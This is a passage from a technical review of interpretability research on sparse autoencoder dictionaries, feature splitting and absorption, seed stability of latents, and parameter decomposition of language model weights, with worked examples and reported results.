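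They calculated this width from a sparse autoencoder trained on one of the teacher's middle layers. The autoencoder had $n = 28{,}665$ latents in use, with an average of $k = 218$ active at a time. Their formula simplifies to $k \ln(n/k)$, which gives 1,065. Guo and colleagues derived the same expression for the critical width of the toy autoencoder.

Dividing this width by the number of latents gives an average of about 0.04 dimensions each, but this average comes from a formula, not from a measurement of how many dimensions each feature uses. It depends heavily on $k$, which the researcher influences through the sparsity penalty. If a stronger penalty halved the number of active latents without changing the total number in use, the minimum width would fall from 1,065 to about 607, even though the teacher would be the same.

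To explain the students' losses, Sarkar and Deka assume that a student of a given width keeps the most important latents and drops the rest. They predict its loss by adding up the importance of the dropped latents, multiplying by a fitted constant, and adding a baseline that doesn't depend on width. These predictions fit the five losses with an $R^2$ of 0.993. But a plain power law in the width, with one more fitted constant, reaches 0.998, so the fit is weak evidence that missing features cause the losses.

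The baseline makes up most of the loss in the wider students. The widest student has the same width and architecture as the teacher, so it has room for everything the teacher stores, yet its loss is still 0.586. That loss must come from something other than a lack of room, such as imperfect or incomplete training. The narrower students also have far fewer parameters, so the comparison doesn't show how much of their extra loss comes from having less room to store features and how much comes from having fewer weights to compute them.

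The researchers also trained linear probes for six broad properties, including whether a text is in French and whether it is about sports. The probes were almost as accurate on the narrowest student as on the teacher, with an average change of 1.3 percentage points. The narrow students must therefore lack something more specific than these properties. Sarkar and Deka suggest that the students lack thousands of fine-grained features that each matter very little, but they didn't check any individually. The measured losses give only a total for each width, and dividing that total among features would require the dictionary.

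### Neurons that recur in other models

One can also count neurons that behave alike in separately trained models. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) ran the same 10 million or so tokens of text through two language models of similar size and correlated every neuron in one with every neuron in the other. They counted two neurons as a match if each was the other's closest counterpart. Because the models were trained separately, a response they share probably reflects something in the data.

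Larger models had more matched neurons, but these made up a smaller share of all their neurons. Across four families of language models with about 100 million to 30 billion parameters, the number of matches grew as the total number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. With an exponent of 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many matches. The exponents for vision models were in the same range.

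The same pattern appeared when the two models differed only in their random seeds. In the smallest Pythia models, 517 of 3,072 neurons (17%) had a match. In the models with 410 million parameters, 5,178 of 98,304 (5%) did. Untrained networks had few matches, and the number didn't grow steadily with size. It also didn't grow steadily in trained networks when the researchers shuffled the inputs of one model, so the matches don't come from the matching procedure alone.

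Dravid and colleagues explain the slow growth with a model of how a network divides a limited budget. They rank features by importance and assume that importance falls as $r^{-\gamma}$, where $r$ is the rank and $\gamma$ is above 1. Each feature has an isolation score $s_r$, which is high if a single neuron responds mostly to that feature and zero if the feature is thoroughly mixed with others. The network maximises

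$$\sum_r r^{-\gamma} \ln(1 + s_r)$$

while the scores can add up to at most a constant times $M$, the total number of neurons. The solution is

$$s_r = \left(\frac{r_0}{r}\right)^{\gamma} - 1 \quad \text{for } r < r_0, \qquad s_r = 0 \quad \text{otherwise}$$

with a cutoff rank $r_0$ that grows as $M^{1/\gamma}$. A larger network isolates more features, but it also isolates the important ones more cleanly, which uses up much of the extra budget. The number of isolated features therefore grows more slowly than the number of neurons.

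The measured exponents correspond to values of $\gamma$ between about 1.4 and 2. Nobody has measured $\gamma$ independently, so the exponents alone don't test the model. A better test is its prediction that matched neurons become more selective as networks grow, while unmatched neurons don't. The researchers found this in both language and vision models, using indirect measures of selectivity. One matched neuron in a 6.9-billion-parameter model picked out JavaScript from a mixture of programming languages almost perfectly.

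In the theoretical model, each feature's cost is its isolation score. The experiment measures only the total number of matched neurons, so it misses any feature that both models store across many neurons, even if they store it equally well. The shrinking share of matches is consistent with growing superposition, but it would also appear if larger models stored more of their shared features along directions that don't line up with single neurons.

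## Tests of whether dictionary features are the network's own parts

Dividing a layer's capacity among the latents of a dictionary tells us about the network only if those latents correspond to parts the network works with. The available tests of this support different claims:

| Claim | Typical test | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A decoder can read the feature | Predict the feature from the activation | The network may never use it |
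| The dictionary has found the feature's direction | Look for the same direction in other dictionaries | All the dictionaries may share a bias |
| The reconstruction can replace the activation | Feed it to the later layers | The network may divide the activation differently |
| Changing the feature changes behaviour as predicted | Add, remove or swap a latent | Other directions may work just as well |

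Shi and colleagues, who use a finer scale of six levels, stress that evidence for one claim need not support another. They cite a toy experiment by Bal on 22 known features whose directions a dictionary had matched closely. Despite this match, the latents for 2 of the features in a well-trained dictionary never activated when the feature was present, and gave no control over it. In a degraded dictionary this happened for up to 17.

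### Red eggs and blue cubes

Even a perfect reconstruction can leave the list of features open. Suppose a network has to name the object in an image, and the only objects are red eggs, red cubes, blue eggs and blue cubes. One layer stores colour along a direction $u$ and shape along a perpendicular direction $v$, and the next layer combines the two to choose a name. If red and cube count as +1, and blue and egg as −1, the activation is

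$$h = (\text{colour})\, u + (\text{shape})\, v$$

A red cube is then at $u + v$ and a blue egg at $-u - v$.

The obvious list has two features, colour and shape. But a list of four features, one for each kind of object, describes the same activations exactly. So does a list with one feature per image. With twenty images, five of each kind, the capacity formula gives these prices:

| Features on the list | Number | Share of a dimension each | Total |
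|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and shape | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Kinds of object | 4 | 1/2 | 2 |
| Single images | 20 | 1/10 | 2 |

The layer uses two dimensions in every case, but the cost of "a feature" varies tenfold.

In this example, the network computes with colour and shape, because those are the properties the next layer reads. A sparse autoencoder is trained only on the activations. Its latents can't be negative, so it needs separate latents for red, blue, egg and cube to describe the properties. Two of these are active on each image, and their values add up to 2. If it instead has a latent for each kind of object, only one is active, with a value of 1.41. Both dictionaries reconstruct the activation perfectly, but the object dictionary has a lower sparsity penalty, so training favours it over the properties the network uses.

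Reconstruction can also favour object latents. If only red cubes are translucent, and the network stores this along a third direction, the four kinds of object no longer lie in a plane. Latents for colour and shape then can't reconstruct them, but four object latents can.

When properties have more values, a dictionary with one latent per object has to be wider than one with a latent per property value. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can have six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, with two active at a time. A larger one can have nine, one for each combination, with only one active at a time. The feature count rises from six to nine although the network is unchanged.

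The longer list can still be useful. If the network treats all red cubes alike, and likewise the other three kinds, then testing one image of each kind covers all of its behaviour. Software testers similarly pick one input from each class that a program handles the same way. But this works only for the cases on the list. For a red pyramid, we can at least predict from the list of properties that the network will store the colour along $u$, whereas the list of four objects gives no prediction.

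### Splitting and absorption

The latents in real dictionaries change with the dictionary's size. Bricken and colleagues found a latent for base64, a way of writing data as text. In a larger dictionary, three latents replaced it: one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded ordinary text. This is called feature splitting.

The larger dictionary may have split a feature into finer ones that the network has, but splitting can also happen when the network has no finer features. Shi and colleagues describe a test by Makelov and colleagues, who drew points from two round clouds in 100 dimensions, so there were exactly two features to find. A randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 latents had a lower combined error and sparsity penalty than the best dictionary of two latents, over a wide range of penalty weights.

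Leask and colleagues looked for both effects in GPT-2 Small. They added latents one at a time from a dictionary of 1,536 latents to one of 768. Latents with no close counterpart in the smaller dictionary tended to improve its reconstruction, which means that dictionary had been missing information. Latents with a close counterpart tended to make the reconstruction worse, because it then included the same information twice.

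Leask and colleagues also trained a sparse autoencoder on the latents' directions, to see whether these were sums of simpler directions. The direction for "Einstein" split into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Many of the parts resembled latents of smaller dictionaries. They conclude that small dictionaries are incomplete and that the latents of large ones can be divided further.

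But being able to break up a direction doesn't show that the network uses the pieces. If part of the network looks up facts about Einstein, it needs the combination, just as the fact lookup in Bushnaq's hypothetical network needs "elephant" and not only "furry" and "large".

Absorption is a related problem, in which a latent for a general feature is inactive on some inputs that have the feature. Suppose a network has perpendicular directions for "starts with S" and for the word "short". The second feature never occurs without the first. With one latent for each feature, both are active on "short", and their values add up to 2. If the latent for "short" instead points halfway between the two directions, it can reconstruct the activation by itself with a value of 1.41. This lowers the penalty and keeps the reconstruction perfect. It also helps an autoencoder that limits the number of active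 latents, because another latent can then be active in place of the one for "starts with S".

Shi and colleagues recount a case of this that Chanin and colleagues found in Gemma 2 2B. A latent for words beginning with S generally detected them well but did not activate on "short", where a latent specific to that word did. When the researchers switched off the specific latent, the model's score for the correct first letter, relative to the wrong ones, fell by more than 6. Switching off any other latent changed the score by less than 0.5. Removing the first-letter direction from the specific latent eliminated the effect.

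The intervention worked, and it showed that part of the "starts with S" feature was in the latent for "short". Latents for other words may hold further parts. The result covers one latent in one dictionary, but it shows why one can't estimate the resources a feature uses from its latent alone.

### Features that survive a change of size

Splitting may be only a passing stage. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) assume that every activation is a sparse sum of fixed "atomic" features, with at most $K$ active at a time. They prove that, under certain conditions, no other dictionary can describe the activations exactly with fewer active latents. A dictionary with fewer latents in total needs at least $2K$ active ones on some inputs.

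One condition is that every combination of $K$ features occurs, at many different strengths. The eggs and cubes don't meet it, since red never occurs with blue and every property has a fixed strength. If the strengths of colour and shape varied independently, a single latent per object could not reconstruct the activation. Whether the theorem applies to a real network therefore depends on which combinations of features occur in it, and at what strengths.

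The theory, like the simplest model of Michaud and colleagues, also predicts that a small dictionary finds the most frequent features and that larger ones keep these and add rarer ones. Peng and colleagues tested this with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the directions in a dictionary of 4,096 latents had a match (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7) in each of the five larger dictionaries. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their directions. The median for principal components, the directions of greatest variance, was 1%.

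General features that had split also reappeared. The best latent for detecting texts that begin with "a" got worse as the dictionary grew, then improved again at the largest sizes. The dip disappeared when the researchers let the smaller dictionaries use as many active latents as the largest ones. Splitting may therefore result mostly from allowing too few active latents.

This is a good reply to the claim that size determines everything a dictionary finds. But 30% of the directions did not persist, and the experiments used embeddings of whole texts, not the layers of a model generating text. They also didn't test whether the models use the features.

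Even if atomic features exist, their prices may not be fixed. Suppose feature 2 occurs only when feature 1 does. Then for any $\lambda \ge 0$,

$$x_1 w_1 + x_2 w_2 = (x_1 + \lambda x_2)\, w_1 + x_2\, (w_2 - \lambda w_1)$$

Peng and colleagues point out that both versions have the same features active on the same inputs, so we can't tell from the activations which is right. If $w_1$ and $w_2$ are perpendicular, each feature has a capacity of 1. Setting $\lambda = 1$ and rescaling the new direction to length 1 lowers both capacities to 2/3.

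### Dictionaries that differ only in their random start

A stricter test keeps the size and the data the same and changes only the random seed, which sets the starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, paired latents across such dictionaries and counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same partner. Only 30% were shared in a dictionary of about 131,000 latents for the language model Llama 3 8B, compared with 42% in a dictionary of about 33,000 for the much smaller Pythia-160M.

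Across nine dictionaries for the smaller model, about 35% of latents appeared in only one of them. Some of these latents could still be described accurately in words, for example as abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A latent that makes sense to a reader may therefore be missing from another dictionary for the same model.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 latents each on one layer of GPT-2. About 52% of latents were stable, reappearing in nearly every other dictionary, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in almost none. To compare the two groups fairly, the researchers switched off four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, because unstable latents are active less often. Removing the stable latents still worsened both the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions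 much more.

The unstable latents pointed in different directions from one dictionary to the next, but together they spanned nearly the same subspace each time. A synthetic experiment shows how this can happen. Of 100 known features in 32 dimensions, 80 had unrelated directions and 20 lay in a single plane. The 80 reappeared almost every time, but the 20 did so only about a quarter of the time, because many sets of directions describe a plane equally well.

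This partly solves the problem of measuring how many dimensions features take up, because we can say that the plane takes up two without deciding how many features are in it. Gerasimov and colleagues caution that they haven't shown that every unstable latent in a real model arises this way.

They also trained dictionaries on a GPT-2 with random weights. Almost none of the latents were stable, although automatic descriptions of them could still score well. The stable latents in the trained GPT-2 therefore reflect something it learned, which good description scores alone would not have shown.

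More training data helps only up to a point. In the same study, the share of unstable latents fell early in training, then levelled off, and was about 8% after 10 billion tokens. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B on different amounts of data and compared them with a reference dictionary trained on 500 million tokens, using the same strict matching as Paulo and Belrose. BatchTopK is a version of TopK that fixes the average number of active latents instead of the number on each input.

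| Training tokens | Latents matching the reference, BatchTopK | Latents matching the reference, ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

With 25 million tokens, reconstruction was already close to the reference's, but most latents did not match. A dictionary can therefore preserve the model's behaviour long before its features stabilise.

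These percentages may be too high for dictionaries trained from independent starting weights. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print as examples, the latent has the same index in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely unless the dictionaries had the same starting weights. The public Gemma Scope dictionaries have this problem too, because their developers used one seed for all of them, according to Paulo and Belrose.

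### Dictionaries with nearly random directions

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) found that dictionaries whose directions stay close to their random start can score nearly as well as fully trained ones on Gemma 2 2B. In their main baseline, each latent's direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting value, while the rest of the autoencoder trained normally.

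| Test | Fully trained | Nearly random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of automatic descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept with one latent | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These directions can learn more than "nearly random" suggests. The dictionary has 73,728 latents in a 2,304-dimensional activation space. If their starting directions are uniformly random, the one closest to a given feature has a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 with it. Turning that direction as far as the limit allows can raise the similarity to almost 0.7. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions completely, the explained variance fell to 0.58 and the score for changing facts fell to around 0.6. Concept detection hardly changed, so that test gives the least evidence that the directions matter.

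They also tested dictionaries on artificial activations whose true directions were known. They built the activations from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with 20 active at a time on average and some active much more often than others, and gave each dictionary 3,200 latents. The dictionaries explained about 71% of the variance. Three of the four types of autoencoder recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, nearly all of them among the most frequent. TopK recovered 43%, and 99.9% when all directions were equally frequent. So a dictionary can recover the true directions, but its explained variance doesn't show whether it has.

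Korznikov and colleagues present this as a criticism of the tests, not of sparse autoencoders themselves. Other tests do distinguish trained dictionaries from controls, and Shi and colleagues describe two. In one, Makelov and colleagues studied how GPT-2 Small predicts which of two names should complete a sentence. They edited a few latents to imitate the effect of changing the prompt. The edits worked markedly better with trained dictionaries than with a dictionary of fixed random directions.

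The other test used a model trained on chess moves, so researchers know the true state of the board. Karvonen and colleagues measured how well single latents picked out properties of the position. The best dictionaries scored 0.48, compared with 0.11 for dictionaries trained on a model with random weights, which suggests that they captured real information about the board. But linear probes scored 0.98, so the dictionaries missed much of what the model represents.

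When an intervention on latents succeeds and a random control fails at the same task, the result is evidence that the learned directions matter for the behaviour tested, such as choosing between two names. It isn't evidence about the rest of the dictionary.

### What dictionaries leave unexplained

Every dictionary leaves a residual, the difference between the activation and its reconstruction. Engels and colleagues measured it for a layer of Gemma 2 9B using public dictionaries of different sizes $N$. Shi and colleagues give their fit for the unexplained share of the variance:

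$$0.186 + 2.708\, N^{-0.317}$$

This is about 31% for 16,384 latents and 22% for a million. If the formula also holds for much larger dictionaries, 18.6% would remain no matter how many latents were added, though another kind of dictionary might do better.

Engels and colleagues could predict part of the residual with a linear function of the activation, so it isn't just noise. Across dictionaries, the prediction explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in an average coordinate of the residual. A list of latents and the capacity each one uses therefore omits any capacity used by this structure.

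A part of the activation with little variance can matter a great deal, as with the parity feature. Gurnee and colleagues split the vectors for various concepts into two components. One consisted of directions chosen for their effect on the words a model produces, and accounted for about 6% to 7% of the variance. Swapping this component between two concepts put the second concept among the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the other component.

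Braun and colleagues found that the direction with the most variance at one point in a network had no effect on the network's behaviour after the first token of a text. A dictionary trained to reconstruct the activations used 593 latents to represent this direction, while one trained to preserve the network's output used two. The number of latents representing a direction can therefore depend more on the dictionary's training objective than on the network.

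Tracing the computation gives a more direct measure of what is missing. Ameisen and colleagues replaced the neurons of an 18-layer language model with 10 million latents and traced how these influence one another. They weighted each path from input to output by its strength, and 39% of the total passed through the residual at some point. The share was 63% when they used a separate dictionary for each layer, with the same total number of latents. These are shares of total path strength, so they aren't comparable with the shares of variance above.

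### Features that need several dimensions

Some of the disagreement between dictionaries may arise because they use single directions to describe features that have no single direction in the network. For example, Engels and colleagues found that language models can represent the days of the week as a circle. Any two perpendicular axes in the circle's plane describe it equally well, so no pair is uniquely correct.

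The capacity formula assigns a capacity to any directions we choose. If we represent the days of the week as seven directions spaced evenly around a circle, each gets 2/7 of a dimension. Twelve months on a separate circle get 1/6 each. If we add a direction halfway between each pair of neighboring days, the share per direction on the first circle drops to 1/7. Each circle takes up two dimensions in every case, so these values reflect how finely we divide the circle.

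Counting bits separately for each day's feature also suggests that the network could switch the seven features on and off independently, whereas a position on the circle fixes the readings of all seven. Specifying a day takes only $\log_2 7 \approx 2.8$ bits if all are equally likely, and that total applies to the circle as a whole. Continuous quantities such as temperature, which Bhalla and colleagues found on curves, don't even have a natural number of directions to count.

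Bhalla and colleagues argue that this explains several complaints about sparse autoencoders. Many sets of latents can cover the same curve, so training with different seeds can produce different but equally valid dictionaries. Turning up one latent pushes the activation off the curve instead of along it, which may be why steering with single latents often fails. A latent that covers a small stretch of a curve can also be hard to describe without the others. These explanations are plausible, but Bhalla and colleagues did not measure how much of the variation between seeds comes from curves.

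As Shi and colleagues note, the circle is compatible with a broader form of the linear representation hypothesis, because its plane is a linear subspace and a linear map can read both coordinates. But it contradicts the assumption that each feature has a single direction, and with it the idea of measuring the capacity features use one direction at a time. The plane still uses capacity, and one can measure how much it overlaps with other subspaces.

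To find such subspaces, Bhalla and colleagues grouped latents that tend to fire together or exclude each other. This recovered groups for temperature and colour, and an unexpected one for the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements. But latents that respond to several things make the groups less distinct, and Bhalla and colleagues describe the method as a workaround until there are better tools. Other researchers split the network's weights instead, which avoids the problem of dividing up its activations.

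### Finding concepts nobody named in advance

In practical comparisons, simpler methods often beat sparse autoencoders. Kantamneni and colleagues trained classifiers for 113 concepts, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers that used a dictionary's latents did no better on average than ones that used the activations directly. Wu and colleagues found that asking a model to mention a concept worked better than increasing the matching latent's activation.

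Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, reply that in all these tasks the researcher names the concept beforehand. They argue that a dictionary is more useful when the researcher doesn't know what to look for. For example, unlike a classifier for a named concept, a dictionary lets the researcher find which of thousands of latents best predict how many people click on a headline, and then read their descriptions.

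This defence is convincing for studying texts. If a latent leads researchers to suspect that headlines about protest attract more clicks, they can test that on new headlines, regardless of whether the language model uses the latent or a dictionary trained with another seed would contain it. A dictionary that misses some interesting concepts, or splits one into three, is still useful for this.

Their other main example is the study of what language models do internally, such as which concepts a model represents after writing the first line of a poem. A dictionary can suggest an explanation here, but because the explanation is about the network, it must be tested with an intervention. The researchers who traced Claude 3.5 Haiku this way judged that they got a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

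## Dividing the weights instead of the activations

A dictionary of activations describes what a layer represents but not the weights that compute it. *Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition*, a post from the interpretability company Goodfire, compares this to studying a program by watching its variables as it runs, without reading the source code. Parameter decomposition instead splits the weights into parts.

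Dividing the weights also changes what counts as a feature. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) suggest defining features as the properties of the input that activate particular parts of the weights. "Cat plus car" would then be a feature only if some part of the network's weights handled that combination specifically.

### Parts that sum to the network

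Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, treats all the weights of a network as one long vector and looks for parts of the same length. The parts must sum to the original weights, few of them should be necessary on any one input, and each should be simple. Training repeats four steps:

1. Penalise the squared difference between the sum of the parts and the original weights.
2. For each input, use gradients to estimate how much the output depends on each part.
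3. Run the network with only the parts that have the highest estimates, and penalise any difference from the original output.
4. Penalise the rank of the matrices in those parts, using a smooth approximation.

A rank-one matrix reads one direction of its input and writes to one direction of its output. A matrix of rank 10 is a sum of ten rank-one matrices, so rank roughly measures how complex a part is.

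Parts can sum to the network's weights and still have nothing to do with how it works. For example, one could train a separate expert network for each kind of input. The experts' weights won't sum to the original weights, but spreading the difference evenly over all the experts corrects the sum, and each input still needs only one expert. To exclude such cases, Braun and colleagues require that the output stay the same when any combination of the parts an input doesn't need is fully or partly removed. They only approximate this test, using gradient estimates.

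### The cost of using a part

The penalties come from description length. Imagine telling someone, for each input, which of the $N$ parts the network used and how strongly. Naming a part takes $\log_2 N$ bits, and recording its contribution takes $a$ bits for each rank-one piece in it. If part $j$ has rank $r_j$, summed over its matrices, one input costs

$$\sum_{j \text{ active}} \left( \log_2 N + a\, r_j \right)$$

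Each part therefore requires its own number of bits, and the total is the sum of these by construction. With 1,024 parts and $a = 5$, a rank-one part requires 15 bits each time the network uses it, and a rank-two part requires 20. These counts don't include the bits needed to specify the weights inside the part.

The value of $a$ also determines how large the parts are. Suppose the network uses two rank-one pieces equally often, and whenever it uses one, it also uses the other with probability $q$. Merging them saves $\log_2 N$ bits when both are in use, but wastes $a$ bits when only one is. Merging is therefore cheaper if

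$$q > \frac{2a}{2a + \log_2 N}$$

With 1,024 parts, the threshold is 17% for $a = 1$, 50% for $a = 5$ and 80% for $a = 20$. At $a = 0$, the shortest description has a single part, the whole network, so Braun and colleagues describe $a$ as a setting for the resolution of the decomposition.

They tested the method on the toy autoencoder with five features in two dimensions. Each column of the autoencoder's matrix $W$ has no effect when its feature is absent. The natural parts are therefore five matrices, each with one column of $W$ and zeros elsewhere. Standard matrix factorisations can't find these parts, because they produce at most as many pieces as the rank of $W$, which is two.

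The new method recovered the true columns with an average cosine similarity of 0.998, though the learned columns were about 11% too short. With five parts, each active feature requires $2.3 + a$ bits.

Even on this small network, the method needed careful tuning. It also needs a lot of memory, because every part is as large as the original network.

### Learning what the network can do without

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, addressed both problems. Each of their parts is a rank-one piece of a single weight matrix, and there can be more parts than the matrix's rank. Instead of estimating importance from gradients, they train small networks to predict it. On each input, every part gets a causal importance $g_j$ between 0 and 1, and training multiplies the part by

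$$g_j + (1 - g_j)\, u_j$$

where $u_j$ is a random number between 0 and 1. A part with an importance of 1 always stays in full. A part with an importance of 0 gets a random multiplier, so the output has to survive many different mixtures of the unneeded parts. A penalty pushes all importances down, which leaves them high only where removing a part would do damage.

On the same toy autoencoder, this method recovered the five columns with a cosine similarity of 1.000 and almost exactly the right lengths. It had 20 parts available and shrank the other 15 to nearly nothing.

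A harder test added a matrix in the middle that copies the two-dimensional activation unchanged. All five features pass through this matrix, but the method divided it into only two parts. The older method failed this test. The copying step needs two parts however many features use it, so there is no natural way to divide those parts among the features. The two parts also aren't unique, since any two perpendicular axes of the plane would work.

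The methods also give different results for the 50-neuron network that Braun and colleagues trained on 100 input features. Both split the matrix leading into the neurons into 100 parts, one per feature. In the matrix leading out of them, the older method also found about 100 parts, while the newer method found 50 that work together, effectively forming one part of rank 50. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* attributes the older result to a badly chosen number of active parts.

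But the newer result also depends on a setting, the strength of the importance penalty. When the penalty was too strong, the output matrix split into roughly one part per feature, and reconstruction got worse. When it was too weak, a single feature activated many parts of the input matrix. Later tests suggest that this network was not sharing neurons to compute 100 functions, so finding 100 parts in its input matrix doesn't show that it performs 100 separate computations.

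### A whole language model

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) extended the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. Removing supposedly unneeded parts at random had proved too weak a test, because an optimiser could find combinations whose removal ruined the output. They therefore added an adversary to search for the most damaging combination during training. They also penalised parts that were important too often.

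They split 24 matrices, which contain about 28 million of the model's parameters, and left out the embeddings. Of the 38,912 rank-one parts, 9,972 were in use after training, and an average token needed 205 of those, or 2.1%. Each part has 1,536 or 3,840 numbers, depending on the matrix, so the parts needed for one token contain between 1% and 3% as many numbers as the matrices do. Together, all the parts in use contain between 15 and 38 million numbers, so the description of the whole model isn't necessarily shorter than its weights.

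How well the parts preserve the model's behaviour depends on what happens to the unneeded ones:

| Parts included | Loss | Training compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unneeded parts scaled down at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only parts with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only parts with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

A figure of 12% means that the original model had reached the same loss after 12% of its training. This is a large drop, although Gao and colleagues' sparse autoencoder for GPT-4 had a figure of only about 10% when it replaced a single layer. The comparison is rough because one model may have used its training compute more efficiently than the other.

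The adversary could do much more damage. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the damage by KL divergence, which is zero if the output probabilities don't change. After 20 steps of searching for a harmful combination, the divergence was 0.83, and after 320 steps it was 40.2. Setting all the weight matrices to zero gives about 67. Some combinations of "unneeded" parts are therefore essential to the model.

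The number of parts in use was nevertheless far more stable than the number of latents in use in a dictionary. When the researchers varied the number of available parts eightfold, the number in use stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000 (by a slightly different count from the one above). In the transcoders they used for comparison, which are dictionaries that predict a layer's output from its input, the number of latents in use grew almost in proportion to the number available.

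The difference arises because transcoders don't have to pass the removal test. Suppose ten near-copies replace one general part, each important on a narrower range of inputs. For a given input, the output is right if only the important copy stays on. But the test also allows the other nine to stay on, which makes the output far too large.

### How many parts a prediction needs

After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for a small set of parts that still produces this prediction. They found a set of six, and removing all the other parts raised the probability to 0.895. Four of the six carry information about gender from "princess" to the next word, and the other two respond to the verb and make a pronoun more likely.

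When an adversary set how much of each other part to leave in, the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005. The six parts can produce "her", but they can't counteract the parts that make other words more likely. A search that included the adversary kept 150 parts, and even then the adversary could lower the probability to 0.443. The number of parts needed for this prediction therefore depends on the criterion used.

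The stricter criterion has a drawback because a network in superposition can fail it through random interference alone. Suppose 1,000 inactive circuits each add $+0.01$ or $-0.01$ to an output at random. Together they typically shift it by about 0.3. An adversary that removes only the negative contributions raises this to about 5. The circuits would then seem important even though they contribute nothing useful on this input.

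To limit this, Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) evaluate the parts with an adversary that must use the same combination for a whole batch of inputs, so it can't exploit the noise on each input. They don't know how much robustness a decomposition should have, but they suggest requiring enough to cover the removals researchers are likely to make.

### Weights that serve no function

Superposition also complicates the connections between features. Multiplying the matrices along the path between two features gives a weight that measures how strongly one affects the other. When features share dimensions, nearly all of these weights are nonzero, even if the network needs only a few. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025), an informal note from Anthropic, calls the unneeded ones interference weights.

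They demonstrate this with the toy autoencoder, which they treat as a network that should copy each feature to its own output. The weights between features are the entries of $W^\top W$. With five features in a pentagon, five of the 25 weights copy features, and the other 20 are side effects of the overlap between feature directions. In their main example, with 100 features in 20 dimensions, 100 weights copy features and 9,900 are side effects.

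When they trained a second network from a different random seed, the copying weights were strongly positive in both networks, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. Bricken and colleagues had seen a similar pattern in the weights between features and output tokens in small language models, which suggests that real models have interference weights too.

In the toy example, useful weights and interference weights could mostly be told apart by size, but Olah and colleagues also built a case where this fails. The network had to compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(Ax + v)$ for 128 features squeezed into 16 dimensions, where $A$ is a sparse matrix and $v$ a constant offset. Only about 200 of the 16,384 possible connections were part of the target. The two kinds of weights overlapped in size, so ignoring small weights would also discard useful ones.

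One proposed way to separate real weights from interference is to compare each weight with its ideal value, the value it would have if training could adjust every connection between features independently. The difference is interference. Another is to remove one weight at a time and measure how much the loss rises, counting the weight as real if the rise is noticeable.

The two definitions can give different results, and both take a lot of computation to apply. With ten million features, there are 100 trillion pairs to check. Olah and colleagues therefore tried to identify real weights using measures that take less computation, such as a weight's size, its average effect and how often it has any effect. These measures worked better for finding the weights that matter most to the loss than for finding every real weight.

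It is less clear whether researchers can ignore interference weights. These weights don't help the network, but they affect its outputs and may be one cause of adversarial examples. Olah and colleagues think AI alignment research can probably set them aside for the most part, but say they are not fully convinced. An analysis that left them out would describe what training selected for, but could miss what the network does on unusual inputs.

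### Whether the parts are unique

Parameter decomposition has an advantage here because it doesn't start from a list of every pair of features. Its parts must also meet a stricter standard than those of an activation dictionary, since they have to account for all the weights and pass the removal test. But meeting this standard doesn't make the parts unique. The stable count in the language model doesn't show that the same parts appear each time, and parts that always work together, like the two that copy a plane, can be mixed without changing their sum.

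Treating such parts as a single larger one requires a rule for when to merge them. Bushnaq and colleagues used a rule based on description length, but they did not tune its main setting carefully. They did most of their analysis on the rank-one parts directly.

The frequency penalty also affects how training divides the weights into parts. Suppose a part is important on 200 tokens in a batch, 100 for one job and 100 for an unrelated one. Splitting it in two doesn't change the ordinary importance penalty, because each token still needs one part. But the frequency penalty multiplies each use by $\log_2(1 + \text{uses in the batch})$, and each new part is used only 100 times, so splitting lowers the penalty from about 1,530 to 1,332. If the frequency penalty is too weak, training tends to produce fewer parts, each with several unrelated jobs.

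An argument from description length supports this form of the penalty. Rounding errors in a frequently used part do damage more often, so its weights need more precision. If the damage grows with the square of the rounding error, a part used four times as often needs one more bit per weight. But Bushnaq and colleagues chose the penalty largely by experiment and don't claim it is the best one.

Not every method requires the parts to sum to the weights. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) describes local loss landscape decomposition, which also looks for sparsely used directions among the weights but reconstructs the gradients for each input instead of the weights.

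### Whether the costs add up

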